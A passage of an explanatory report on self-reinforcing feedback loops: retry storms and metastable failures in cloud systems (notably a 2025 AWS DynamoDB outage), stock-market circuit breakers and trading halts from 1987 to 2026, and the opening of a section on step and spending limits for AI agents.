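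Many operators run their systems above the safe load because staying below it would leave much of their equipment idle. Retries also look beneficial in everyday statistics. If 1% of requests fail at random, one retry reduces the failures to 0.01%. Brooker warns that a team watching only its daily error rate may keep adding retries, which can turn a small outage into a retry storm.

### How retries multiply across layers

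A request to a cloud service often passes through several programs before it reaches a database. If three programs in a chain each make up to four attempts and the database never responds, one user request produces 4·4·4 = 64 database requests.

The multiplication is much weaker in a partial failure. Suppose only the database fails, and each request to it fails independently with probability p. The layers keep trying until one attempt succeeds or all 64 have failed, so the average number of database requests is

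1 + p + p² + … + p⁶³ = (1 − p⁶⁴)/(1 − p).

| Share of database requests that fail | Average requests if one layer retries | Average requests if three layers retry |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 47 |
| 100% | 4 | 64 |

Compared with retries at one layer, retries at three layers add almost no load when half of the requests fail, but they produce 16 times the load when all requests fail. A developer who tests the system with occasional errors won't notice the problem.

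Load can multiply at lower failure rates if several layers fail at once. Mehan and Saluja (2026) calculate in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* that if three layers each fail half of their requests and allow three retries, the load at the end of the chain can reach 6.6 times its normal level. This is an upper bound because real queues fill up and servers then discard requests.

### Server leases that expired during recovery

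According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two copies of a program that updates DynamoDB's network addresses interfered with each other at 11:48 PM Pacific time and left an empty address record. Engineers restored the record by 2:25 AM.

By then another AWS system, the DropletWorkflow Manager, had fallen behind. It holds a lease on each physical server that hosts customers' virtual machines and checks the server's state every few minutes. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so they failed during the outage and the leases gradually expired. Virtual machines already running were unaffected, but a physical server without a lease could not accept new ones.

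When DynamoDB recovered, the manager tried to renew the leases. There were so many servers that attempts timed out before the manager could finish them, and it then queued more attempts. The manager could make no progress, a state AWS describes as "congestive collapse".

AWS does not say how many leases the manager could process, but a made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose 10,000 servers need leases, the manager can establish ten leases per second, and an attempt expires after five minutes. The first 3,000 attempts succeed. The other 7,000 expire, and the manager adds 7,000 new attempts to the end of the queue. If the manager still has to work through the expired attempts first, this takes almost 12 minutes, and by then the new attempts have expired too. The manager can continue like this indefinitely without establishing another lease.

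AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other measures, engineers throttled incoming work at 4:14 AM and began restarting selected machines that ran the manager. The restarts emptied the queues, and processing times fell. By 5:28 AM, three hours after the database's address record was repaired, the manager had leases on all the servers.

To solve this problem, the manager needed a limit on how much work it took on at once. In the invented example, it could admit 3,000 attempts, finish them within five minutes and then admit the next group. A cap on retries would not have worked, because every server eventually needed a lease.

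The throttle also affected customers. New virtual machines could start again from 5:28 AM, but many requests for them failed with the message "request limit exceeded". These refusals continued for much of the morning, long after the leases had recovered. Engineers began relaxing the throttles at 11:23 AM, and AWS reports normal operation from 1:50 PM. Some of the throttling was necessary to protect other overloaded systems. AWS does not say how many requests it refused, so outsiders cannot judge whether it could have relaxed the throttles sooner.

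### Health checks that removed working capacity

After the leases recovered, a system called Network Manager had to send network settings to new virtual machines and process a large backlog from the night. By 6:21 AM, the settings were delayed. New machines started but could not communicate until their settings arrived.

This delay disrupted the health checks for AWS's load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic among many machines. The health-check system brought new virtual machines into service before their network settings arrived, so some checks failed even though the load balancers and the machines behind them were healthy. The system removed those load balancers and machines from service, then put them back when the next check succeeded.

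The alternating results increased the checking system's load, which delayed further checks. The delays triggered automatic failover, which stops sending traffic to an availability zone (a separate group of data centres within a region). This took more working capacity out of service for load balancers that used several zones.

Failover protects customers only if the remaining zones have enough spare capacity. If three zones each run at 60% of capacity and one drops out, the other two run at 90%. If all three start at 70%, the remaining two would have to run at 105%. AWS reports that customers had connection errors where the remaining capacity was too small.

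AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM, engineers switched off automatic failover, which brought all the healthy capacity back and ended the connection errors. But until they switched it on again at 2:09 PM, the load balancers would not have failed over automatically if a zone had really failed.

The health checks were part of a reinforcing loop, but this may not have been a metastable failure. The network delays that started the alternation lasted until 10:36 AM, an hour after engineers had broken the loop. The loop might have stopped on its own once the delays ended.

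The failed checks also disrupted Lambda, an AWS service that runs customers' programs on demand. Starting at 7:04 AM, they caused some of Lambda's internal machines to shut down, and AWS could not easily replace them while launches of new machines were impaired. AWS throttled background tasks to leave capacity for requests that needed an immediate answer. It restored enough capacity by 11:27 AM and cleared the delayed tasks by 2:15 PM.

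### Limits that AWS promised afterwards

AWS announced a "velocity control" that will limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger failover. Such a limit reduces the damage from false alarms, even when the system can't tell them from real failures. It also leaves some broken machines in service during a real failure. Suppose the limit were 20% and a fault disabled 30 of 90 machines. The load balancer could remove only 18 of them, so 12 of the 72 machines still in service would be broken, and about one request in six would fail.

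AWS also promised to improve throttling in the systems that distribute data to virtual machines, by limiting incoming work according to queue length. Unlike a fixed rate limit, this can respond to a loss of capacity. A fixed limit of 100 tasks per second is safe for a system that can process 120, but if a fault cuts its capacity to 50, the queue can grow by 50 tasks every second. A limit based on queue length would tighten as the queue grew, although a delayed measurement could make it overreact, as in any correcting loop.

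AWS also plans new tests of how the lease manager recovers. It disabled the program that had left the address record empty, pending a fix. The report includes no test results for the promised limits.

### Which tools lower the loop gain

Exponential backoff makes each wait before a retry longer than the last, for example one second, then two, then four. Jitter randomizes the waits so that programs that failed together don't all retry together. A retry budget limits retries to a set proportion of normal traffic. With load shedding, an overloaded server refuses some requests so that it can finish others. A software circuit breaker stops calls to a service when too many fail, waits for a set time and then tests whether the service has recovered.

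The table shows the effect of these tools at 700 new requests per second during a long failure in which no request succeeds. Each request can be retried up to three times.

| Tool | Requests sent per second | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate retries | 2,800 | – |
| Exponential backoff | 2,800, after the longest waits have passed | Retries arrive later |
| Backoff with jitter | 2,800 on average | Retries arrive later and more evenly |
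| Retry budget of 10% | 770 | Loop gain falls |
| Circuit breaker | A few tests while the breaker is open | Loop gain falls almost to zero |
| Load shedding | Up to 2,800 | Loop gain falls once the server can answer accepted requests in time |

Backoff with a fixed number of retries helps in a short failure but does not reduce the total number of retries in a long one. With waits of one, two and four seconds, the third retry comes after seven seconds, so it can succeed if the fault lasts only five seconds.

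Researchers disagree about whether backoff can end a retry storm. *MSF-Model* (Habibi, Lorido-Botran and colleagues, 2023) concludes from experiments on a replicated database that exponential backoff alone was not enough and may delay detection of the problem. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that backoff ended the storm in its model. But programs in that model repeat an unanswered request every four steps without any limit, so longer waits also reduce the number of retries sent in a given period. If each program gives up after three retries, longer waits delay those retries but don't reduce their total number.

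Jitter prevents the spikes that occur when many programs fail at the same moment. If 1,000 programs all retry after exactly five seconds, the server receives 1,000 requests at once. If each waits a random time between zero and ten seconds, the server receives about 100 requests per second, with the same average wait and the same total number of requests.

A lack of jitter slowed recovery from Google's cloud outage of 12 June 2025. Willison (2025), quoting Google's incident report on his blog, describes the trigger as a policy change that activated new code without appropriate error handling. According to the report, as reproduced on the status page of Ventrata, a company that posted about the outage, many copies of a program called Service Control restarted in some larger regions and overloaded the database table on which they all depended. Google acknowledged that the program lacked the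 appropriate randomised exponential backoff. Full recovery in one region took up to about two hours and 40 minutes, while engineers limited the rate of restarts and sent traffic to other databases.

A retry budget of 10% means that retries can raise the load by a factor of at most 1.1. By the rule of Huang and colleagues, a server with a capacity of 1,000 requests per second is then safe up to about 909 new requests per second, compared with 500 if every request can be retried once. The budget does little harm in normal times, because if 1% of requests fail, it covers all their first retries. But if 20% fail, at least half of the failed requests get no retry, including some that would have succeeded on a second try.

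Load shedding breaks the loop by keeping the queue short. In the example from Huang and colleagues, 1,400 requests per second arrive at a server that can handle 1,000. Half are first attempts and half are retries. If the server clears its queue and immediately refuses 400 requests, about 200 of each kind, senders repeat only the 200 refused first attempts. The next load is then 700 first attempts plus 200 retries, or 900 requests, which the server can handle. This works only if refusing a request takes the server much less processing than answering it.

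A circuit breaker is more drastic because, if it opens when 60% of requests fail, it also blocks the 40% that would have succeeded. Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest a milder alternative, in which the server keeps retries in a separate queue and handles original requests first. A server with a capacity of 1,000 could then answer all 700 original requests and use the remaining capacity for retries.

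### Measured savings and false positives

In *RetryGuard*, Tavori, Bremler-Barr and colleagues (2025) tested several retry rules on AWS. They built an application in which Lambda programs write to a DynamoDB database, then raised the traffic beyond the database's capacity. Lambda scales up almost instantly, but in an initial test the database took nearly 20 minutes to catch up. Their own method, also called RetryGuard, turns off retries when the share of rejected requests stays high for some time, but still lets new requests through.

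| Retry rule | Retries per request | Requests rejected | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS "legacy", with backoff | 2.09 | 19.8% | 10.3 |
| AWS "standard", with backoff and jitter | 1.08 | 19.4% | 3.3 |
| AWS "adaptive", with a token bucket | 0.52 | 19.6% | 1.7 |
| RetryGuard | 0.05 | 18.8% | 1.0 |

The share of rejected requests hardly changed, because the database could complete only a limited number of writes, however often the programs tried. The retries mainly prolonged each Lambda run, which the customer pays for. Tavori and colleagues point out that cloud companies may have little incentive to prevent this, since the extra usage adds to their revenue.

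RetryGuard can also switch off retries that would have succeeded. When Tavori and colleagues made it react faster, it eliminated over 90% of unnecessary retries under light overload, but these mistakes raised the share of rejected requests under normal load from 1.0% to 5.3%.

Mehan and Saluja compared retry rules in a simulated chain of five services. In the most severe scenario, 60% of requests failed at three of the services. With no retries, 55.4% of requests succeeded. With up to three retries, backoff and jitter, 41.5% succeeded, because retries took queue space and processing time from new requests. This happened even though the load rose by only 34%, far less than the tenfold increase their formula predicted. A retry budget that shrank as failures increased kept the success rate at 54.9%.

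Disabling retries gave the best results in all three simulated scenarios. The simulation therefore supports the claim that a retry budget prevents most of the harm, but not that the retries it still allows are useful. Showing that would require a test with brief, isolated faults, which retries are meant to handle.

Mehan and Saluja also found 113 retry configurations in 23 popular open-source projects written mainly in Python. About 31% of the configurations retried without waiting, and only one used jitter. The sample is small and their search missed many retry loops, but the results suggest that programmers often ignore the standard advice.

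### Metastable failures at other companies

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports to find out how common metastable failures are. They identified 21 probable cases and added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the previous decade were metastable failures.

About 45% of the public cases began with an engineer's mistake or a hidden software fault, and about 35% with a surge in load; some had several triggers. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. Engineers used load shedding in more than 55% of cases, and also restarted servers, added capacity or changed settings. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and the longest lasted over three days. The cases are failures serious enough for a company to publish a report, so these figures probably overstate the typical outage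 length.

The AWS outage of 2025 fits this pattern in its trigger, its length and the use of throttling and restarts. Huang and colleagues note that engineers often don't know how far to reduce the load, which prolongs the recovery. Engineers may also concentrate on repairing the trigger, which is not enough once the loop sustains itself.

Retry limits do not prevent every metastable failure. At Twitter, a test at peak load lengthened the job queue, which used more memory. The system then spent more time on garbage collection, which frees unused memory. This slowed the jobs and made the queue even longer. Engineers had to reduce the load several times before the success rate stopped falling, and it stayed below the company's target until they restarted the service.

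### Predicting failures and proving their absence

Testing every combination of load, queue length and retry settings on a real service would take too long. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro et al., 2025) describes tools developed at AWS that start with a fast mathematical model, check its predictions in simulations and then test selected settings on real equipment. The model tracks how many requests are in the queue and how many are waiting for a retry, and calculates whether each number is likely to rise or fall.

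In one example, a server can handle ten requests per second and normally receives five. Each request times out after five seconds and can be retried up to five times. The load rises to 15 requests per second for ten minutes, then returns to five. The server remains overloaded after the surge if its queue can hold 150 requests, but recovers if the queue can hold only 35.

The time limit explains the difference. The server can answer 50 requests in five seconds, so a request at the end of a queue of 35 gets an answer after about 3.5 seconds. A request at the end of a queue of 150 waits 15 seconds, and its sender has tried again by then. With a shorter queue, the server rejects more requests during the surge but answers the accepted ones in time.

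*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of model to estimate how much throttling a recovery requires. Its server also handles ten requests per second, but it normally receives 9.5, and each request allows three retries. Ten minutes after a surge fills the queue to about 100 requests, the server is still overloaded. The model predicts that throttling new requests to eight per second will let it recover quickly, and a simulation confirms this.

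Huang and colleagues' general rule guarantees recovery only below 10/4 = 2.5 requests per second. An operator who relied on that rule would refuse 74% of normal traffic, compared with 16% under the limit of eight. A good model could therefore let operators refuse far fewer customer requests when throttling. Its estimates still need checking, since Isaacs and colleagues found 20% more retries on real cloud equipment than in their simulation and had not yet explained the difference.

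*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a metastable state in its model requires a feedback loop. A loop alone is not enough. An ordinary queue has such a loop, because requests left over from one round return to the queue in the next, but it eventually drains if no new requests arrive.

Adding retries can change this. In their small example, a server handles three requests per round. When more than four are waiting, senders repeat one request for each one over four, up to three per round, and the repeats join the queue one round later. By their equations, a single surge of nine requests drains completely, but after a surge of ten, the queue settles at seven. The server then removes three requests per round and three repeats replace them, which continues forever even if no new requests arrive.

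The paper also describes a procedure for finding such states. It runs two copies of the model on the same inputs, one starting from empty queues and the other from a suspect state. If the copies can enter a repeating cycle without reaching the same state, and their outputs differ somewhere in that cycle, the suspect state is metastable.

The 2026 paper by Farahbakhsh and colleagues presents a method for proving that a system recovers despite containing a dangerous loop. The designer must show that the system postpones actions that could disturb other parts until those parts are stable, and then takes such actions only tentatively. The researchers used the method to redesign a program that manages servers for a large gaming platform, where the number of active servers had swung up and down during an earlier incident. Each proof covers only the kinds of shock that the designer includes in it,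 so a system proven to recover from server crashes could still fail after a surge in traffic.

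## Trading halts and deliberate delays in stock markets

Many stock exchanges stop trading for some minutes, or for the rest of the day, when prices fall too far. These halts, called circuit breakers, are the model for proposals to pause fast-spreading posts and to halt AI agents. They respond to a feedback loop much like a retry storm. Falling prices lead people and programs to sell, and the sales push prices down further. A halt is less selective than a retry limit because it also shuts out buyers, who could end the fall.

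### How selling feeds on itself

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 22.6% in a day, according to Connault's blog post for the stock exchange IEX. Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?* describes a loop among human traders, in which the fall scared some into selling, and their sales lowered prices and scared others. Some of the selling was automatic. Many large investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling more as prices fall. Their programs sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the underlying shares, which lowered share prices and triggered more insurance sales.

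The loop gain depends on how much the programs sell and on how many buyers there are. Suppose a 1% fall leads to automatic sales of $2 billion, and it takes $2.5 billion of sales to push prices down 1%. The gain is 2/2.5 = 0.8, so an initial fall of 1% grows to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5%. If half the buyers withdraw, $1.25 billion of sales is enough to push prices down 1%. The gain is then 2/1.25 = 1.6, and prices keep falling until the programs run out of shares to sell or the buyers come back.

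A trading halt doesn't change the programs' selling rules, so they will try to sell just as much when trading resumes. The pause helps only if buyers use it to check the news, find money and place orders, because those orders lower the gain of the feedback loop.

After the crash, American exchanges adopted the first market-wide halts in 1988. *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives their history. Trading stopped for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400, then about 12% and 19%. By 1996, share prices had risen so much that the same point falls equaled 4.5% and 7%. Regulators raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points. On 27 October 1997, the Dow hit the first trigger after losing only 4.5%, and after a 30-minute halt it fell to the second. The industry concluded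 that neither fall had justified a halt, and the exchanges switched to triggers based on percentage falls.

### The present American rules

The market-wide thresholds now refer to the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, and to its closing value on the previous day.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 PM | From 3:25 PM |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | trading continues |
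| 20% | closed for the day | closed for the day |

Each of the two shorter halts can happen only once a day, so after the first, the index has to fall another six percentage points before trading stops again.

Individual stocks have price bands under a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. The exchanges compute a stock's average price over the past five minutes and block trades too far above or below it. For the most heavily traded stocks above $3, the band is 5% either way during most of the day and wider near the opening and the close (NYSE, 2015), though the exchanges dropped some of the wider bands in 2020. If the price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes.

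Because the average moves with the price, the band limits how fast the price can change. If a share falls steadily and trades evenly, its five-minute average lags the current price by two and a half minutes. A fall of 1% a minute leaves the price about 2.5% below the average, well inside the band. The price reaches the edge of the band only if it falls by about 2% a minute. A share can lose a large part of its value in an hour without a pause if it falls gradually.

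### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The flash crash of 2010 is the best evidence that a very short pause can work. It began when a fund manager set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500) to protect the value of shares it owned. According to the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), as summarised in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the manager's algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

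This resembles a rate limit, but the limit rose with the trading activity it was supposed to blend into. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and passed them on to one another. According to the joint report, such firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. If each contract the algorithm sold changed hands k times within a minute, it added k to the volume, and the algorithm sold 0.09·k more contracts in the next minute. That part of the loop has a gain above 1 if k exceeds about 11. The true k is unknown, but the design let rising volume speed up the sales even when few of the trades came from buyers who kept the contracts.

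FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports from the same findings that the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 PM. All long-term sellers together sold about 80,000, while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange, CME Group, paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explains that the safeguard is meant to stop a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none.

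After the pause, prices stabilised and then rose, even though the algorithm went on selling until 2:51. If it sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in that time, it was selling about 7,000 a minute, compared with 2,700 before the pause. The market recovered although its largest seller had sped up, so the main problem seems to have been a lack of buyers, who returned after the pause.

CME Group (2010) attributes this to the pause, which it says gave traders the chance to provide liquidity, the supply of orders that lets others trade without moving the price much. CME was praising its own safeguard, and a single episode has no control group. The pause also came exactly at the day's low, when any measure would have seemed to work. Still, the market turned so abruptly that the pause is a more convincing explanation than coincidence.

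The pause covered only the futures. Buyers also disappeared from the market for individual shares, and some shares traded for a penny. The whole market fell 9%, just short of the 10% drop that would have stopped all trading under the rules at the time. In June the SEC approved five-minute halts for any stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The exchanges later replaced these halts with the price bands and lowered the thresholds for market-wide halts.

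FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the two regulators agreed that the five-second pause had worked well, but thought it could be too short if major news hit the market. Traders can find out in seconds whether a price is an error, but they need longer to decide how a war or an epidemic affects a company's value.

### China's breaker of January 2016

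China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5% in the early afternoon. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% within a few minutes. On 7 January the first halt came within a quarter of an hour of the opening, and the market closed for the day about two minutes after it reopened. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

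The narrow gap between the thresholds was a large part of the problem. Anyone who still held shares after the first halt knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day, and that everyone else knew it too. It therefore made sense to sell at once, even for someone who thought the price was fair. This is known as the magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt sell sooner and so bring the halt closer. The Chinese regulator gave it as a reason for withdrawing the rule.

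The breaker may not have caused the crash, since investors were also worried about weak manufacturing, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. But bad news alone does not easily explain why prices fell so fast immediately after each reopening. In response to the Chinese experience, an SEC advisory subcommittee recommended in 2016 that the first American threshold rise from 7% to 10%, but the SEC left it at 7%.

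### The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers

Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing show in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that a magnet effect can arise even if nobody panics. In their model, two groups of investors disagree about how much a share will pay at the end of the period. Both groups know all the news, and both avoid any risk of losing everything. The optimists borrow to buy shares from the pessimists.

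Let V₁ be the price if everyone were an optimist, V₂ the price if everyone were a pessimist, and w the optimists' share of total wealth. While the market is open and has no breaker, the price P satisfies

1/P = w/V₁ + (1 − w)/V₂.

With V₁ = 100, V₂ = 95 and equal wealth (invented numbers), P is about 97.4.

Now suppose a halt is about to begin. An investor who has borrowed to buy shares cannot sell them during the halt, however bad the news gets, and could lose everything. The optimists therefore have to pay off their loans before trading stops, by selling shares to the pessimists. The pessimists will buy them only at their own valuation, so the price falls to 95.

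If the share was worth 100 in the morning and the breaker trips at a 5% fall, trading stops at 95. The halt can be triggered by news that would have lowered the price by only 2.6% in a market without a breaker. Investors also anticipate the halt. As the price nears 95, each piece of bad news both lowers the expected payment and makes a halt more likely, so the price reacts more strongly.

According to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, the breaker generally lowers prices in the model. It also raises volatility, the size of price swings from moment to moment, and makes the price more likely to reach the threshold. But it narrows the range between the day's highest and lowest prices, because trading stops before they can move further apart. A regulator who judged the breaker by that range would think it had calmed the market.

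The model leaves out the main benefit claimed for halts, which is time to think, because its investors already understand the news and no buyer is missing by accident. The basic version also keeps the market closed until the share pays out. A borrower faces much less risk in a 15-minute halt, which should weaken the magnet effect. The theory therefore fits China's 7% threshold, which closed the market until the next day, better than the first American threshold, which halts trading for 15 minutes.

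### Four halts in March 2020

The 2012 US thresholds were first triggered during the COVID-19 pandemic. The times and closing figures in the table come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from trading firms. The daily lows come from the SEC's order.

| Day in March 2020 | S&P 500 down 7% at | Lowest point | Close |
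|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 AM | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 AM | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 AM | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 | 12:56:17 PM | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The SEC agreed that they had caused no harm but called the evidence on calming inconclusive. Prices swung less from second to second after the halts, but they normally do so as the morning goes on, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, which left almost no earlier trading to compare with. For some shares the swings grew after a halt. The SEC still made the rules permanent, because trading had stopped and restarted properly. All the shares in the index were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

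The working group also saw no sign of a magnet effect, arguing that the index kept falling after the halts and settled at levels unrelated to 7% or 13%. This is good evidence that the 13% threshold did not pull prices down, because on 16 March the index came within one percentage point of it and then turned back up. It is weak evidence about the 7% threshold, since a magnet effect there would occur before the first halt. Better evidence comes from 11 March, when the index fell by as much as 6.07% and then recovered.

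A study by the World Federation of Exchanges found that, just before the halts, traders held back from aggressive orders rather than rushing to sell. It also found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative afterwards. The federation represents exchanges, which run the breakers. Only the halt of 18 March followed a long period of trading that could be studied, lasting more than three hours. On 16 March there was only one second of regular trading before the market reached the threshold.

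By contrast, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, found that share prices in Taiwan rose faster as they neared the upper daily limit, though they found only weak evidence of a similar effect near the lower one. Moise (2023), who studied the bands for single shares during the pandemic, notes that earlier research on the benefits of circuit breakers, mostly on other countries or older data, gives conflicting results. The results may conflict because the effect depends on the design. Traders have a strong reason to rush if reaching a threshold would lock them in overnight, but little reason if it would only trigger a short halt and the next threshold is far away.

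### Korea's hundred pauses

South Korea's stock market repeatedly reached its trading limits in 2026. Its market-wide circuit breaker has thresholds of 8%, 15% and 20%. The first two stop trading for 20 minutes, and the exchange then spends ten minutes collecting orders for a single-price auction (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). Korea also has a milder pause, the sidecar, which targets program trading, one link in the feedback loop. If futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of 200 large companies, move 5% and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading in the direction of the move for five minutes, while other orders go through as usual.

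Sidecars had interrupted trading on South Korea's two stock markets 72 times by late July (Lee, 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*). The count reached 101 on 24 November, and the hundredth was a pause on program buying during a rise (홍, 2026, *벌써 101번째 사이드카 …‘미장’ 외국인 피리 소리에 ‘춤바람’ 난 ‘국장’*). The full circuit breaker tripped for the tenth time that year on 6 November, three minutes after the market opened, following a fall in American technology shares (The Korea Herald, 2026, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*).

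On 28 and 29 July, a sidecar was triggered first, and prices kept falling until they triggered the full circuit breaker. Critics quoted by Lee blame the magnet effect before the pause and a flood of delayed orders after it. Im (2026) adds in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* that the trigger cannot distinguish a disrupted market from an ordinary adjustment between futures and shares. These objections are reasonable, but a pause followed by a further fall would also occur if the sidecar had no effect. Some economists see the falls as an overdue correction after the country's main index, the KOSPI, rose to 9,000.

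A new product had meanwhile strengthened the loop. In May, Korea allowed funds that promise twice the daily return of a single share, such as Samsung Electronics. Suppose a fund has assets N and promises L times the share's return, so it holds a position worth L·N. If the share falls by a fraction x, the position shrinks to L·N·(1 − x) and the assets to N·(1 − L·x). To restore the promised ratio, the fund has to sell the difference between what it now holds and what it should hold:

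L·N·(1 − x) − L·N·(1 − L·x) = L·(L − 1)·N·x.

With L = 2, a fund with $1 billion must sell $100 million after the share falls 5% and buy $100 million after it rises 5%. It rebalances this way every day, regardless of anyone's opinion of the share.

*Leveraged ETF fiasco weighs on Lee administration's economic team* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate by the bank Citi that small investors lost about $38.7 billion on these funds in a month. Eric Balchunas, an analyst at Bloomberg, said the Korean shares were less liquid than those in larger markets, so "the tail can wag the dog more easily". He did not think the funds were the basic cause, because investors around the world wanted memory chip shares at the time.

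The Korean government wanted the power to cut the funds' ratio from 2 to 1.5 or even 1 in a turbulent market, which would lower the loop gain. By the formula, a ratio of 1.5 reduces the forced trades by more than 60%, and a ratio of 1 ends them. But cutting the ratio from 2 to 1.5 requires the funds to sell half of N, as much as after a 25% fall in the share, so a regulator who waits for a crash would add to it. The government also planned to add friction for small investors through a cap on the funds' share of a portfolio and higher trading costs, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea steps up leverage ETF curbs after market rout* (2026).

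### Lost trading and late prices

The four American halts in March 2020 lasted an hour in total, or 0.7% of the month's trading time of about 143 hours. This percentage understates the disruption, because many people most wanted to trade during that hour. Investors who have to meet a payment or reduce a risk can't wait as easily as those who are merely nervous, so they have a good reason to sell early if they expect halts.

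Halts also delay price discovery, the process by which trading reveals what buyers and sellers think something is worth. On three of the four days in 2020, S&P futures had already fallen overnight to their 5% limit, which forbids trades below that level but allows them above it. Sellers who thought the right price was 8% lower could not trade there, so nobody knew how far prices would have to fall when the stock market opened. The limit may have contributed to the sudden falls at the opening.

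The exchanges tried to fix this. According to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, CME widened the overnight limit from 5% to 7% and now reopens its futures five minutes before shares resume trading after a halt, to show where prices are heading. NBC Miami reported that futures on the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, briefly fell to the 7% limit overnight in April 2025, during the sell-off over new American tariffs, and then rebounded. The old limit would have stopped the fall at 5%.

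The United States introduced a sidecar in 1988 and dropped it in 1999, also because of concern about price discovery. Lee describes a compromise used in Hong Kong. When a major share moves too far within five minutes, it can trade only within a fixed price range for the next five. Investors can still sell if they find a buyer within that range. But if the right price is below the range, hardly anyone will buy, and trading effectively stops.

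Whether a halt is worth these drawbacks depends on why prices are falling. In 2010 American share prices fell 9% in a few minutes without a matching change in the companies' value, and a pause that brought buyers back did almost no harm. In March 2020 prices fell in response to real bad news, and Chen asked, according to MIT Sloan, whether such frequent halts were necessary during a fundamental shock. A circuit breaker triggered only by prices cannot distinguish the two cases. This favours short halts and widely spaced thresholds, because a mistaken halt then does little harm.

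### Delays aimed at the race for speed

Some exchanges and economists have proposed much shorter delays to address a different problem. Fast traders compete to react first to a price change, and the winner profits at the expense of people whose orders are a moment out of date. Suppose a fund has an order at the exchange IEX to buy at the current market price of $10.00, and the price drops to $9.98 on another exchange. A fast trader who sees this first can sell to the fund at $10.00 and buy the shares back for less.

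IEX prevents this by sending incoming orders through a coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). In that time the exchange receives the new price and adjusts the fund's order. The delay works because it applies to the fast trader's order but not to the adjustment.

A 350-microsecond delay does very little against runaway selling. If a selling loop takes one second per round, the delay slows its growth by about 0.035%. Even a loop with one-millisecond rounds would keep about three quarters of its growth rate. The delay doesn't change the loop's gain in either case, so a fall that feeds on itself continues.

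Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and execute them together at a single price. They studied brief gaps between the price of S&P futures and that of a fund that tracks the same index. Gaps typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed, so traders' heavy spending on speed only affected who captured it.

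In an auction, being first matters only if news arrives just before the orders are due. If the fastest trader leads by a time δ and auctions take place every τ, the lead is useful a fraction δ/τ of the time. With a lead of 100 microseconds and an auction every 100 milliseconds, that fraction is 0.1%. Investors would wait 50 milliseconds on average, which few people would notice.

Auctions this frequent would not stop a crash either, because a program that sells more every time the price falls could submit its orders to the next auction. The auctions that reopen a market after a halt use the same single-price method, but they collect orders for minutes, which gives people time to read the news and decide to buy.

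## Limits on the steps, spending and interaction of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own next step, whereas trading programs usually follow rules that someone wrote in advance, such as selling more when prices fall. The agent reasons about a task, calls a tool such as a search engine or a database, reads the result, and repeats this until it concludes that the task is finished. Agents need this loop to be useful because few long tasks succeed on the first attempt. But an agent that cannot finish may keep working and spending money until something stops it.

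### Why each failed attempt costs more than the last

A single stuck agent usually has a loop gain of about 1, because each failed attempt leads to one more. The total number of attempts grows steadily rather than exponentially, but it can grow indefinitely.

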